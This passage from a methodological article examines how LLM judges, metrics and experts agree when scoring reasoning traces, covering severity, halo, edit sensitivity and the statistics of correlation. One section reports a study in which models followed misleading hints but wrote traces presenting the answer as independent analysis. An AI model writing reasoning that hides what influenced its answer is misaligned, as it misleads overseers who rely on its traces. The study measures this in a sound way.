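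| GPT-4o-mini without expert steps | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

Without the expert steps, the judge gave every model high marks, and its scores were almost unrelated to the experts' scores. It had to produce its own list of what good reasoning would include. A judge that cannot identify the usual cause of hospital pneumonia could easily write a list that the wrong explanation fully covers.

The experiment's design partly explains this contrast, though. The experts and the judge with the reference both scored each explanation by checking which of the listed steps it contained, while the judge without the reference measured something else. The high correlations therefore show that GPT-4o-mini can recognize a given step in a medical explanation much as an expert can, but they are weaker evidence that the score measures reasoning quality. An explanation loses points if it reaches the answer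 by a different valid route, but not if it makes a dangerous claim that leaves the listed steps intact.

The ranking of models is another reason for caution. Google's MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score, although it answered only 38 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 69 percent for OpenAI's o3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models can reason partly correctly towards a wrong answer, or reach a right one through flawed reasoning. Longer explanations may also score higher because they include more of the listed steps.

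The reference also helps only if the judge can use it. Zhou and colleagues had ten models judge explanations from Llama-3.3-70B. Seven, including GPT-4o-mini, gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55. The other three, small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave averages from 0.70 to 0.89. Rewording the prompt had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's average, which stayed between 0.54 and 0.57. These are all averages over many questions, so the differences on single explanations could be larger.

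Other medical studies have found anything from weak to very close agreement. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies on tasks ranging from diagnosis to counselling. In 13 that reported a correlation between judge and experts, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The result can also depend on how researchers combine the experts' opinions, because a judge can fairly easily match one expert when the experts disagree. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority only 51 percent.

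### The same traces, three different results

Changing the judge can also change the results for the same traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young counted a trace as faithful if it acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer. The rubric that Pathak and colleagues used defines "faithfulness" as internal consistency, so the two studies' faithfulness scores are not comparable.

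Three classifiers then sorted the same 10,276 traces.

| Classifier | How it decides | Traces counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Text patterns and a panel | Sends traces without a match to GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which vote | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

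The panel only receives traces that the text patterns missed, so the second figure cannot be lower than the first. The first figure is also a little doubtful because it doesn't match Young's breakdown by hint type, where the text-pattern rates average about 82 percent when weighted by number of cases. The other two figures match their breakdowns.

The panel method and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed most on traces with hints that appeal to someone's opinion. The panel method counted 97 percent of these traces as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 only 54 percent. Of the traces they disagreed on, the panel method counted 883 as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 counted two. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, barely above chance agreement. For the type Young calls grader hints, the two rates differed by less than 3 percentage points.

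A typical disputed trace mentions that the professor suggested B, then says that the model also arrives at B after careful analysis. Text-pattern matching classifies the trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because it presents the answer as the product of independent analysis. The model being tested had given a different answer without the hint, so its analysis probably was not independent, which favours the stricter reading. However, a reader can still learn about the hint from the trace. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to decide between them.

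The choice also affects which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.67. Whether a new faithfulness metric appears valid could therefore depend on which of the two it is compared with.

### What essay grading shows about severity

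Psychologists who study human raters distinguish several kinds of rating error, and a large study has applied their methods to judge models. The study concerns student essays, not reasoning traces. The task is similar, because the judge reads a long text and gives it several scores according to a rubric. But an essay has no correct final answer to anchor its grade, so the size of the errors may differ considerably for traces.

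In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. Twelve judge models each graded, three times, 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The rubric has five parts worth up to 200 points each. Most of the judges also graded 1,400 English essays that two trained people had marked.

Severity is a rater's tendency to give scores that are too low or too high overall. For five of the judges, the table shows the average difference between their totals and the human scores.

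| Judge | Difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the most severe judge differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays, but all twelve correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure severity, because subtracting the same number from all of a judge's scores does not change the correlation.

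The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and Sunkavalli had no information about who graded them. This makes it uncertain how far each judge is from a proper standard, but it doesn't affect the 219-point gap between judges. The English essays, which two trained raters scored, give a clearer comparison with people. The raters differed in average severity by about 1 percent of the scale, while the judges spread over 15 to 33 percent of it. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe, but rewording the Portuguese one had little effect.

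If one judge rates every trace in a study, a constant difference in severity does not affect its correlation with a metric. But it matters a great deal when researchers use a cutoff, for instance to report what share of traces are sound. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56 percent of all the essays in the sample failed under Amazon's Nova Lite but would have passed under the human scores. Sunkavalli then estimated the judge's average error from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. This cut the wrongly failed essays to 10 percent, but the judge now wrongly passed 16 percent. The correction shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot fix disagreements about individual essays.

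### Halo, new versions and repeated ratings

Halo occurs when a judge's overall impression influences its ratings of separate qualities. If an elegant opening leads a judge to give higher marks for grammar, argument and evidence alike, the separate marks are less informative than they appear. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between the separate scores after a statistical model accounted for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity.

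Sunkavalli regards it as an open question whether judges show more halo than trained people, since the values evidently depend on the essays and on the statistical model. In the planned comparison, judges had an average halo of 0.26 and trained people 0.15, but the judges had rated the Portuguese essays and the people the English ones. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges rate two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters. On both sets, the median judge showed less halo than either person, with 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one set, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other.

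In a test with six of the cheaper judges, requesting each score in a separate call roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16. For the Filtered Reasoning Score, GPT-4o-mini gives all four ratings in one call, so halo could well affect them too.

A new version of a judge model can be more severe or more lenient than the one before it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores were 45 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's. Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The provider also withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so Sunkavalli could not have repeated the earlier ratings.

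Pearson's correlation hardly reflected the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, rising from 0.51 to 0.53, but quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most heavily, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. If a study of reasoning traces switched to a new version of its judge halfway through, and the second half covered different models, the change in the judge's severity could look like a difference in reasoning quality. A simple precaution is to have both versions rate the same set of texts. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes.

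By contrast, each judge's scores were fairly consistent when it rated the same essay again. On a scale where 1 means that a judge's repeated scores vary only because the essays differ, nine of the twelve judges reached at least 0.80 with a single rating, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from Sunkavalli's fairly high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

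Good repeatability did not make the scores accurate. Sunkavalli found that the best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained raters on only one of four sets of English essays. Averaging several ratings reduces random variation but does not correct for a judge that is always too strict.

### Harmless edits and edits of substance

A judge that gives every trace a 4 is perfectly repeatable, and also useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, designed a test that would expose it. They edit a text and see whether the judge's verdict changes. The verdict should stay the same if the edit leaves the quality of interest alone, and it should change if the edit alters that quality. The test gives two numbers:

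*S* (invariance) = the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

*R* (sensitivity) = the share of edits of substance after which the verdict changes

*S* and *R* are informative only together, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Most earlier research on judge bias measured only *S*, for example by checking whether extra length or different formatting changed a verdict.

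Chen and colleagues applied the test to overclaiming in science, where a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports saying that a method "may improve predictions in one river basin". Some edits widened a claim's scope, for instance from one basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim by deleting "may", adding "substantially" or leaving out the conditions under which the result held. The harmless edits changed things like tone, formatting and clause order.

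If a language model decided which edits change a claim, the test might only compare one model's blind spots with another's. Chen and colleagues therefore had three human annotators judge 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited or what kind of edit it was. Each annotator decided independently whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. On average, any two annotators agreed on 85 percent of the pairs. An edit stayed in the test only if most annotators saw the intended effect, and a type of edit stayed only if agreement on it reached 75 percent. This left 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged.

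The seven judges graded the sentences on a scale, and Chen and colleagues chose the cutoffs that turned the grades into verdicts.

| Judge | *S*: verdict held after harmless edits | *R*: verdict changed after edits of substance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 |
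| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of harmless edits (*S*) but changed it after only 31.9 percent of substantive edits (*R*). *S* is high partly because Chen and colleagues chose a cutoff for each judge that kept it at 0.90 or above. A different cutoff would have raised *R* and lowered *S*. When judges are steady enough to ignore most harmless edits, they also miss about two thirds of the substantive ones. They still respond to substance to some extent, since they changed their verdict almost six times as often after a substantive edit as after a harmless one.

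Even the figure for harmless edits may be too favourable. It excludes two types of harmless edit, padding and added detail, because the annotators could not agree on whether they changed the claim. These were the edits that made sentences longer, and other researchers have found that length influences judges.

The judges changed their verdicts after 44.5 percent of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but after only 21 percent of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". A judge's repeatability was a poor guide to its sensitivity to edits. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive of the seven judges, gave the same grade only 41 percent of the time when it graded the same sentences again, while Llama 4 Scout, the least sensitive, did so 97 percent of the time.

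Most of the seven are small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. Overclaiming in single sentences is also narrower than the quality of a whole reasoning trace, where a judge may spot a wrong number more easily than a missing "may". The two-part test would work just as well on traces, and on metrics as well as judges. TRACE fails both parts on the example about Lena's pens, because removing the hesitation raised its score and making the amounts false did not change it.

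## Computing the correlation between metric and judge

The correlation between a metric's scores and a judge's scores on the same traces depends on the choice of statistic, on whether each data point is a trace, a model or a benchmark, and on how the researcher handles ties, difficulty and length. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, examined 24 recent papers on judges and found that authors almost never present their handling of ties, refusals and invalid outputs as a deliberate choice.

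### Five traces, two judges and four statistics

In the following invented example, a metric scores five traces and two judges rate them from 1 to 5.

| Trace | Metric | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 5 | 5 |

Which judge agrees better with the metric depends on the statistic.

| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B |
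|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Pairwise accuracy, without ties | 90% | 100% |

Trace 5 dominates Pearson's correlation because its metric score is far above the rest and both judges rate it highest. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, which removes the large gap between trace 5 and the other traces.

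Kendall's tau-b and pairwise accuracy both compare the traces two at a time. Five traces make ten pairs. The metric and judge A order nine of them the same way and one the opposite way. Judge B gives four traces the same rating, so it separates only four pairs, and the metric gets all four right. Pairwise accuracy ignores the other six pairs. Tau-b doesn't:

tau-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / √(pairs the metric separates × pairs the judge separates)

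For judge B this is 4 / √(10 × 4), or 0.63. The metric loses credit for separating traces that the judge rated equal. Judges that use a five-point scale produce many ties, so a reported pairwise accuracy means little unless the paper explains how it handled the ties.

The right statistic depends on what the metric is for. Someone who wants to pick the best of several solutions needs the metric to rank them correctly, and pairwise accuracy measures that directly. A developer who uses the score as a training reward also cares about the distances between scores, which rank correlations ignore.

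Rao and Callison-Burch show algebraically that Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b are equal when the metric and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts. Reporting all three on such data therefore gives no more evidence than reporting one.

### Agreement and chance

With verdicts, many papers report only how often two raters agree. The agreement rate can look impressive when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose 10 of 100 traces contain an error, and a judge finds five of them and raises no false alarms. It agrees with the true labels on 95 traces, but a judge that never reports an error would still agree on 90.

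Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that finds five errors reports an error in 5 percent of traces, and the true rate is 10 percent. By chance, the judge and the true labels would agree on 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95, or 86 percent of traces. Their observed agreement is 95 percent, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / 0.14, or 0.64. Kappa is 0 for the judge that never reports an error. The correlation for the better judge is 0.69. Its kappa is a little lower because it reports errors only half as often as they occur, and correlation mostly ignores this difference in severity.

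Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how much raw agreement overstates judges' performance. They ran 21 judge models on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The gap is clearest on JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the objectively correct one of two responses. GPT-4o matched the label 66.7 percent of the time, but guessing would match about half the labels, and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31. GPT-4.1, the judge in the TRACE study, matched 75.1 percent, with a kappa of 0.49. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6 percent, with a kappa of 0.88. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so some judges might do better in ordinary use.

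Norman and colleagues found their largest gap between match rate and kappa on MT-Bench, a set of conversations where people could prefer either response or call a tie. The judges matched people 79 to 85 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. However, with chance agreement at one third, a match rate of 85 percent gives a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because the match rate excludes pairs that people called ties.

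The choice of benchmark also changed the ranking of the judges. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences and JudgeBench measures how well a judge finds the correct answer, so a judge that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

The same correction for chance agreement applies when a metric predicts a judge's choices. TRACE matched GPT-4.1's preference on 64 percent of mathematics prompts. If GPT-4.1 chose each model's response about equally often, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.29.

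### Traces, models or benchmarks

A correlation can also change completely depending on whether it compares traces across problems or within a single problem. Suppose a metric gives two traces on an easy problem 0.80 and 0.82, and a judge rates them 5 and 4. On a hard problem, the metric gives two traces 0.50 and 0.52, and the judge rates them 2 and 1. Pearson's correlation over all four traces is 0.93, yet within each problem the metric gives the higher score to the trace that the judge rated lower. The overall correlation is high only because the metric and the judge both give lower scores on the hard problem.

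Something similar happens with TRACE's correlation of 0.741 with benchmark accuracy. Kim and Yang publish averages for seven groups of question sets, which are enough to separate the effect of difficulty from differences between models. In the table, the accuracy and TRACE columns are averages over the seven models. The last two columns give the Pearson correlation between accuracy and TRACE *across* those models, recalculated from the published averages, and its 95 percent interval.

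| Question sets | Accuracy | TRACE | Correlation across models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98% | 0.662 | −0.05 | −0.78 to 0.73 |
| ARC | 95% | 0.644 | −0.16 | −0.82 to 0.67 |
| MMLU | 88% | 0.637 | 0.71 | −0.09 to 0.95 |
| MMLU-Pro | 77% | 0.594 | 0.53 | −0.37 to 0.92 |
| AIME | 71% | 0.600 | 0.32 | −0.57 to 0.86 |
| GPQA | 62% | 0.567 | 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| SuperGPQA | 52% | 0.538 | 0.29 | −0.59 to 0.86 |

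The accuracy and TRACE columns have a correlation of 0.99 across the seven groups, so TRACE is very good at separating easy question sets from hard ones. It is much less consistent at distinguishing better models from worse ones on the same questions, where the correlations range from −0.16 to 0.92 and average 0.37.

Kim and Yang compute a separate correlation for each model, but this doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, because each model still answers both easy and hard question sets. To remove it, we have to compare models or traces on the same questions.

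The intervals come from a standard approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size everywhere:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The interval on that scale is *z* ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of independent points. Converting both ends back gives the interval for the correlation. For AIME, *z* is 0.33 and the margin is 0.98, so the interval runs from −0.65 to 1.31, or from −0.57 to 0.86 as correlations. The data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relation to a strong positive one.

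With only seven models, leaving one out can change the correlation substantially. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1 raises the AIME correlation from 0.32 to 0.53, and leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowers it to 0.21. GPQA is the only group whose interval excludes zero, and that result depends heavily on Qwen-Turbo, which had by far the lowest accuracy and the lowest TRACE score. Without Qwen-Turbo, the correlation is 0.74 and the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.97. On GSM8K and ARC, nearly all the models answered at least 95 percent correctly, so there was little variation in accuracy for TRACE to predict.

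A judge's ratings probably also fall as questions get harder, so difficulty can inflate a metric's correlation with a judge in the same way. One remedy is to subtract each problem's average from both the metric's scores and the judge's ratings before correlating them. Another is to compare only traces that answer the same problem. Kim and Yang did this in their test against GPT-4.1, and TRACE's results there were much more modest.

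Rubrics with several yes-or-no criteria raise a related problem. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two criteria. One is common and easy to judge, with a kappa of 0.9, and the other is rare and hard to judge, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa well above 0.8, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. They recommend reporting both figures, along with agreement on each item's overall verdict.

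### Perfect agreement on five models

Studies that compare whole models usually include only a few. *OmniCoT* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about 360-degree images, such as which object someone would face after two turns, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge their reasoning. One of the resulting scores combines the share of a model's steps that are correct with the share of the necessary steps that it included.

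Five models were tested on real photographs, and ranking them by reasoning score gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, a rank correlation of 1.0. On the main benchmark, which uses synthetic scenes, the published scores for the same five models give a rank correlation of 0.90. For all 21 models on that benchmark, it is 0.86.

The drop from 1.0 to 0.90 is the smallest possible with five models, because it takes just one swap between neighbours in the ranking. Perfect agreement is still unlikely to be luck, since five models can be ranked in 120 ways and a random ranking would match only one of them. But the five models ranged from LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, with 12 percent accuracy on the photographs, to Gemini 3 Flash, with 30 percent. Almost any sensible measure would put models that far apart in roughly the right order. Similarly, if two judges agree perfectly on the ranking of five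 models, that doesn't establish that either could rank models of similar ability, let alone two traces from one model.

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) is a good example of how to report a correlation from a small sample. The probe tests how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across eight models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.643 with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Because the 95 percent interval runs from −0.11 to 0.93, Oliveira claims no established relation. With 100 independent models, the interval around 0.643 would be about 0.51 to 0.75. The arithmetic would be the same if the scores were compared with a judge's ratings instead of a benchmark.

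Oliveira estimates that the eight models come from only about five separate lines of training, since some share data or a developer. If we count them as five independent points instead of eight, the interval widens to between −0.55 and 0.97.

Large studies have a less obvious version of this problem. Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.741, with an interval from 0.683 to 0.791. They calculate the interval as if all 273 pairs of model and question set were independent, but the pairs come from only 7 models and 39 question sets. If we count only the 39 question sets as independent, the interval widens to between 0.56 and 0.86.

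A better method is the cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws problems at random with replacement, keeping all the traces for each problem, until the new sample has as many problems as the original. The researcher then recalculates the correlation, repeats the process thousands of times and uses the middle 95 percent of the results as the confidence interval. Drawing single traces instead would usually make the interval too narrow, because traces on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If the conclusion is meant to hold for new models, the researcher has to draw whole models too.

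### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error in either measure lowers a correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, known as the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the judge)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that would reappear if we measured again. Suppose a metric correlates 0.50 with a judge, and the reliabilities are 0.80 for the metric and 0.70 for the judge. The product of the reliabilities is 0.56, and its square root is about 0.75, so the corrected correlation is 0.50 / 0.75, or 0.67. This estimates the correlation without random error in either measure. Two measures with these reliabilities could not be expected to correlate above 0.75, even if they measured exactly the same thing.

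Applying the correction requires knowing how consistent the judge is, which studies often leave out, as Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette*. Consistency depends on the judge's settings. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1.

The correction only accounts for errors that change from one measurement to the next. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, the mistake counts as reliable variation. Suppose that 39 percent of the variation in a judge's ratings reflects reasoning quality, 31 percent reflects a fixed preference for short traces, and 30 percent is random, so the judge's reliability is 0.70. Suppose also that a metric measures only shortness, with a reliability of 0.80, and that length is unrelated to quality. The metric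 will correlate with the judge at √(0.80 × 0.31), or 0.50, and the correction will raise this to 0.67. These are the same figures as before, but this metric contains no information about reasoning quality.

Real judges can be both consistent and biased. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. It chose the response in one position about 69 percent of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often. On JudgeBench, swapping the two responses changed its verdict on 37 percent of pairs. Sunkavalli's essay judges were also more repeatable than accurate.

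Many metrics are perfectly repeatable by construction. TRACE gives the same trace the same score every time, so a repeat test would put its reliability at 1, even though its classifier mislabels many sentences. Measuring the judge's reliability by its agreement with other judge models is stricter than a repeat test because it treats one judge's quirks as error, but it still counts any bias the judges share as reliable.

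The corrected correlation can exceed 1. An observed correlation of 0.70 with reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70 gives 1.08, which usually means one of the reliabilities is too low or the two measures share errors. Researchers should therefore report the uncorrected correlation and both reliabilities next to any corrected correlation.

### Random pairings and the effect of length

A score or a correlation is easier to interpret if we know what it would be without any real connection. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) built such a comparison for answers to opinion questions from Reddit. Because these answers are short and open-ended, effect sizes may be quite different for reasoning traces, but the method carries over.

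Krishnappa and colleagues had five small models answer 11,528 questions and used several metrics to measure how similar each answer was to what people on Reddit had written. They then paired every question with the model's answer to a different question and ran the metrics again. The mismatched answers have the same lengths and style as the real ones, so their scores are a floor. BERTScore, a widely used measure of similarity in meaning, gave the real answers about 85 to 87 percent and the mismatched answers only 1 to 3 points less.

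They expressed differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Cosine similarity, another measure of closeness in meaning, separated real answers from mismatched ones with a *d* of about 2, which is very large. But it barely separated the five models, with *d* below 0.1. The precision part of BERTScore seemed to separate them better, with a *d* of up to 0.63.

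Most of that difference came from length. Given the same prompt, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 12 words on average and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 33. When Krishnappa and colleagues removed the part of each score that length could predict, the largest difference between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09.

Both checks work for a metric and a judge. For length, the usual tool is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures agree among traces of equal length. If *r* is the correlation between metric and judge, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with length, then

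partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Suppose the metric and the judge correlate at 0.50, and each correlates with length at −0.60. The partial correlation controlling for length is (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.22. More than half of the original agreement could come from both giving shorter traces higher scores. But controlling for length may also remove some real differences in quality, because a trace that repeats itself for pages is both longer and worse.

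For a random floor, shuffling the judge's ratings only among traces on the same problem is more useful than shuffling them across all traces. Shuffling across all traces gives a correlation close to zero, which is not very informative. In the earlier example with four traces, shuffling within problems gives an average correlation of 0.95, slightly higher than the real value of 0.93. The real pairing of scores and ratings therefore adds nothing beyond the difference between the two problems. Similarly, shuffling among traces from the same model tests whether the metric and the judge agree only about which models are good.

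### Whether one metric beats another

Researchers who introduce a metric usually also want to show that it agrees with the judge better than older metrics do. Suppose a new metric correlates 0.50 with a judge on 100 traces and an old one correlates 0.40. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap is the wrong test, because both correlations use the same traces and the same ratings. If the judge rates one trace strangely, that lowers both correlations.

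The probability that a gap between two metrics' correlations with the judge arises by chance depends on how similar the metrics are. Williams's test, a standard method for comparing correlations that share a variable, accounts for this. If the metrics correlate with each other at 0.80, a gap of at least 0.10 in either direction would appear about 8 percent of the time when the two are equally good. If they correlate at only 0.20, it would appear about 36 percent of the time. When metrics are similar, their correlations with the judge rise and fall together from sample to sample, so a gap is less likely to appear by chance.

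Williams's test assumes independent traces, so the cluster bootstrap is safer when there are several traces per problem. The researcher calculates both correlations on each random sample of problems and records the difference. If the middle 95 percent of the differences lie above zero, the new metric's lead is probably real for that judge and that kind of problem.

When the judge chooses between two responses to each prompt, only the prompts on which two metrics make different predictions help compare them. Suppose the metrics disagree on 25 prompts, and the new one matches the judge on 15 of them and the old one on 10. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42 percent of the time. Adding prompts on which the metrics agree wouldn't change this, so a large benchmark can still provide very little evidence about which metric is better.

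## What agreement with a judge implies about reasoning quality

A metric that agrees with a language model judge may not agree with experts, even if the judge does. Yet researchers usually infer from these two agreements that the metric measures reasoning quality. Suppose a new metric correlates 0.60 with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of reasoning traces, and the result passes the checks for difficulty, length and sample size. A researcher might then cite the correlation of 0.73 that Pathak and colleagues found between GPT-4o-mini and their annotators. Both correlations are respectable, but they are too low to guarantee that the metric correlates positively with the experts' ratings.

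### The range of the third correlation

In the following invented example, experts rate four traces for soundness, and a metric measures only how short they are. The judge gives higher scores for both soundness and shortness.

| Trace | Experts | Metric | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound and long | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Unsound and short | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Sound and long | 4 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Sound and short | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

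The judge's ratings correlate 0.71 with the experts' and 0.71 with the metric. The correlation between the metric and the experts is zero.

To see how far apart they can be in general, call the correlation between metric and judge *a* and the one between judge and experts *b*. Rescale all three sets of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can then split the metric's scores and the experts' ratings into a part that the judge's ratings predict and a leftover part that has no correlation with the judge:

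metric = *a* × judge + √(1 − *a*²) × metric's leftover

experts = *b* × judge + √(1 − *b*²) × experts' leftover

Multiplying the two lines and averaging over all traces gives the third correlation:

correlation of metric and experts = *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) × correlation between the leftovers

The values of *a* and *b* do not limit the correlation between the leftovers, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The third correlation can therefore lie anywhere within *ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). For 0.60 and 0.73, this is 0.44 ± 0.55, or about −0.11 to 0.98, so the metric could agree almost perfectly with the experts or have a slightly negative correlation with them.

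Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third one only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1, a condition that Wiseman and Sørensen (2017), in *Bounds with Imperfect Instruments*, credit to Langford and colleagues (2001). In our case the sum is 0.89. Because the judge's correlation with the experts (*b*) is 0.73, the metric would have to correlate above 0.68 with the judge to rule out zero correlation with the experts. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, show how strong the first two correlations must be to guarantee any chosen level for the third. The metric would have to correlate at about 0.96 with the judge to guarantee a correlation of 0.50 with the experts.

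Safer and Watson were interested in variables that different studies had investigated. The same usually happens with judges, since one team tests the judge against people and another later uses it on different traces. The formula assumes that all three correlations describe the same traces, so the range may be wrong if the judge agrees less with experts on the new traces. For example, the judge may have reached 0.73 partly by checking answers, so *b* might be well below 0.73 in a study limited to traces with correct answers.

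These limits describe extreme cases. To reach −0.11, the leftovers would have to be perfectly opposed, which is unlikely in real data. If they are unrelated, the third correlation is *ab*, or 0.44. This is also the average if we treat every arrangement of scores that fits *a* and *b* as equally likely. So agreement with a judge does count as evidence, and 0.44 is a reasonable first guess, though it is well below the 0.60 that the researcher would report. Experts' ratings are also an imperfect measure of reasoning quality. If they correlate 0.85 with it, and their errors are unrelated to the metric, the best guess for the metric's correlation with reasoning quality falls to 0.37.

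The guess of 0.44 can be too low or too high. If the metric and the experts both detect errors that the judge misses, their leftovers correlate positively and the metric's correlation with the experts is above 0.44. If the metric and the judge share a bias that the experts lack, as in the example with short traces, the leftovers correlate negatively and the metric's correlation with the experts is below 0.44.

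### Agreeing about style

A simple model makes the effect of a shared preference easier to see. Assume that every trace has a certain quality and a certain style, where style means anything other than quality that a metric or judge responds to, such as brevity or confident wording. Assume also that the two are independent and standardized. A score's loading on each factor is then its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between metric and judge is

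(metric's quality loading × judge's quality loading) + (metric's style loading × judge's style loading)

as long as their remaining errors are unrelated. Suppose the judge has a loading of 0.6 on both quality and style, and the metric has loadings of 0.3 on quality and 0.7 on style. They correlate at 0.18 + 0.42, or 0.60, although the metric correlates only 0.30 with quality. Style accounts for 70 percent of the agreement.

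With this judge, any metric whose two loadings add up to 1 gets the same 0.60. The last column of the table shows the partial correlation between metric and judge, controlling for style.

| Quality loading | Style loading | Correlation with judge | Controlling for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | – |

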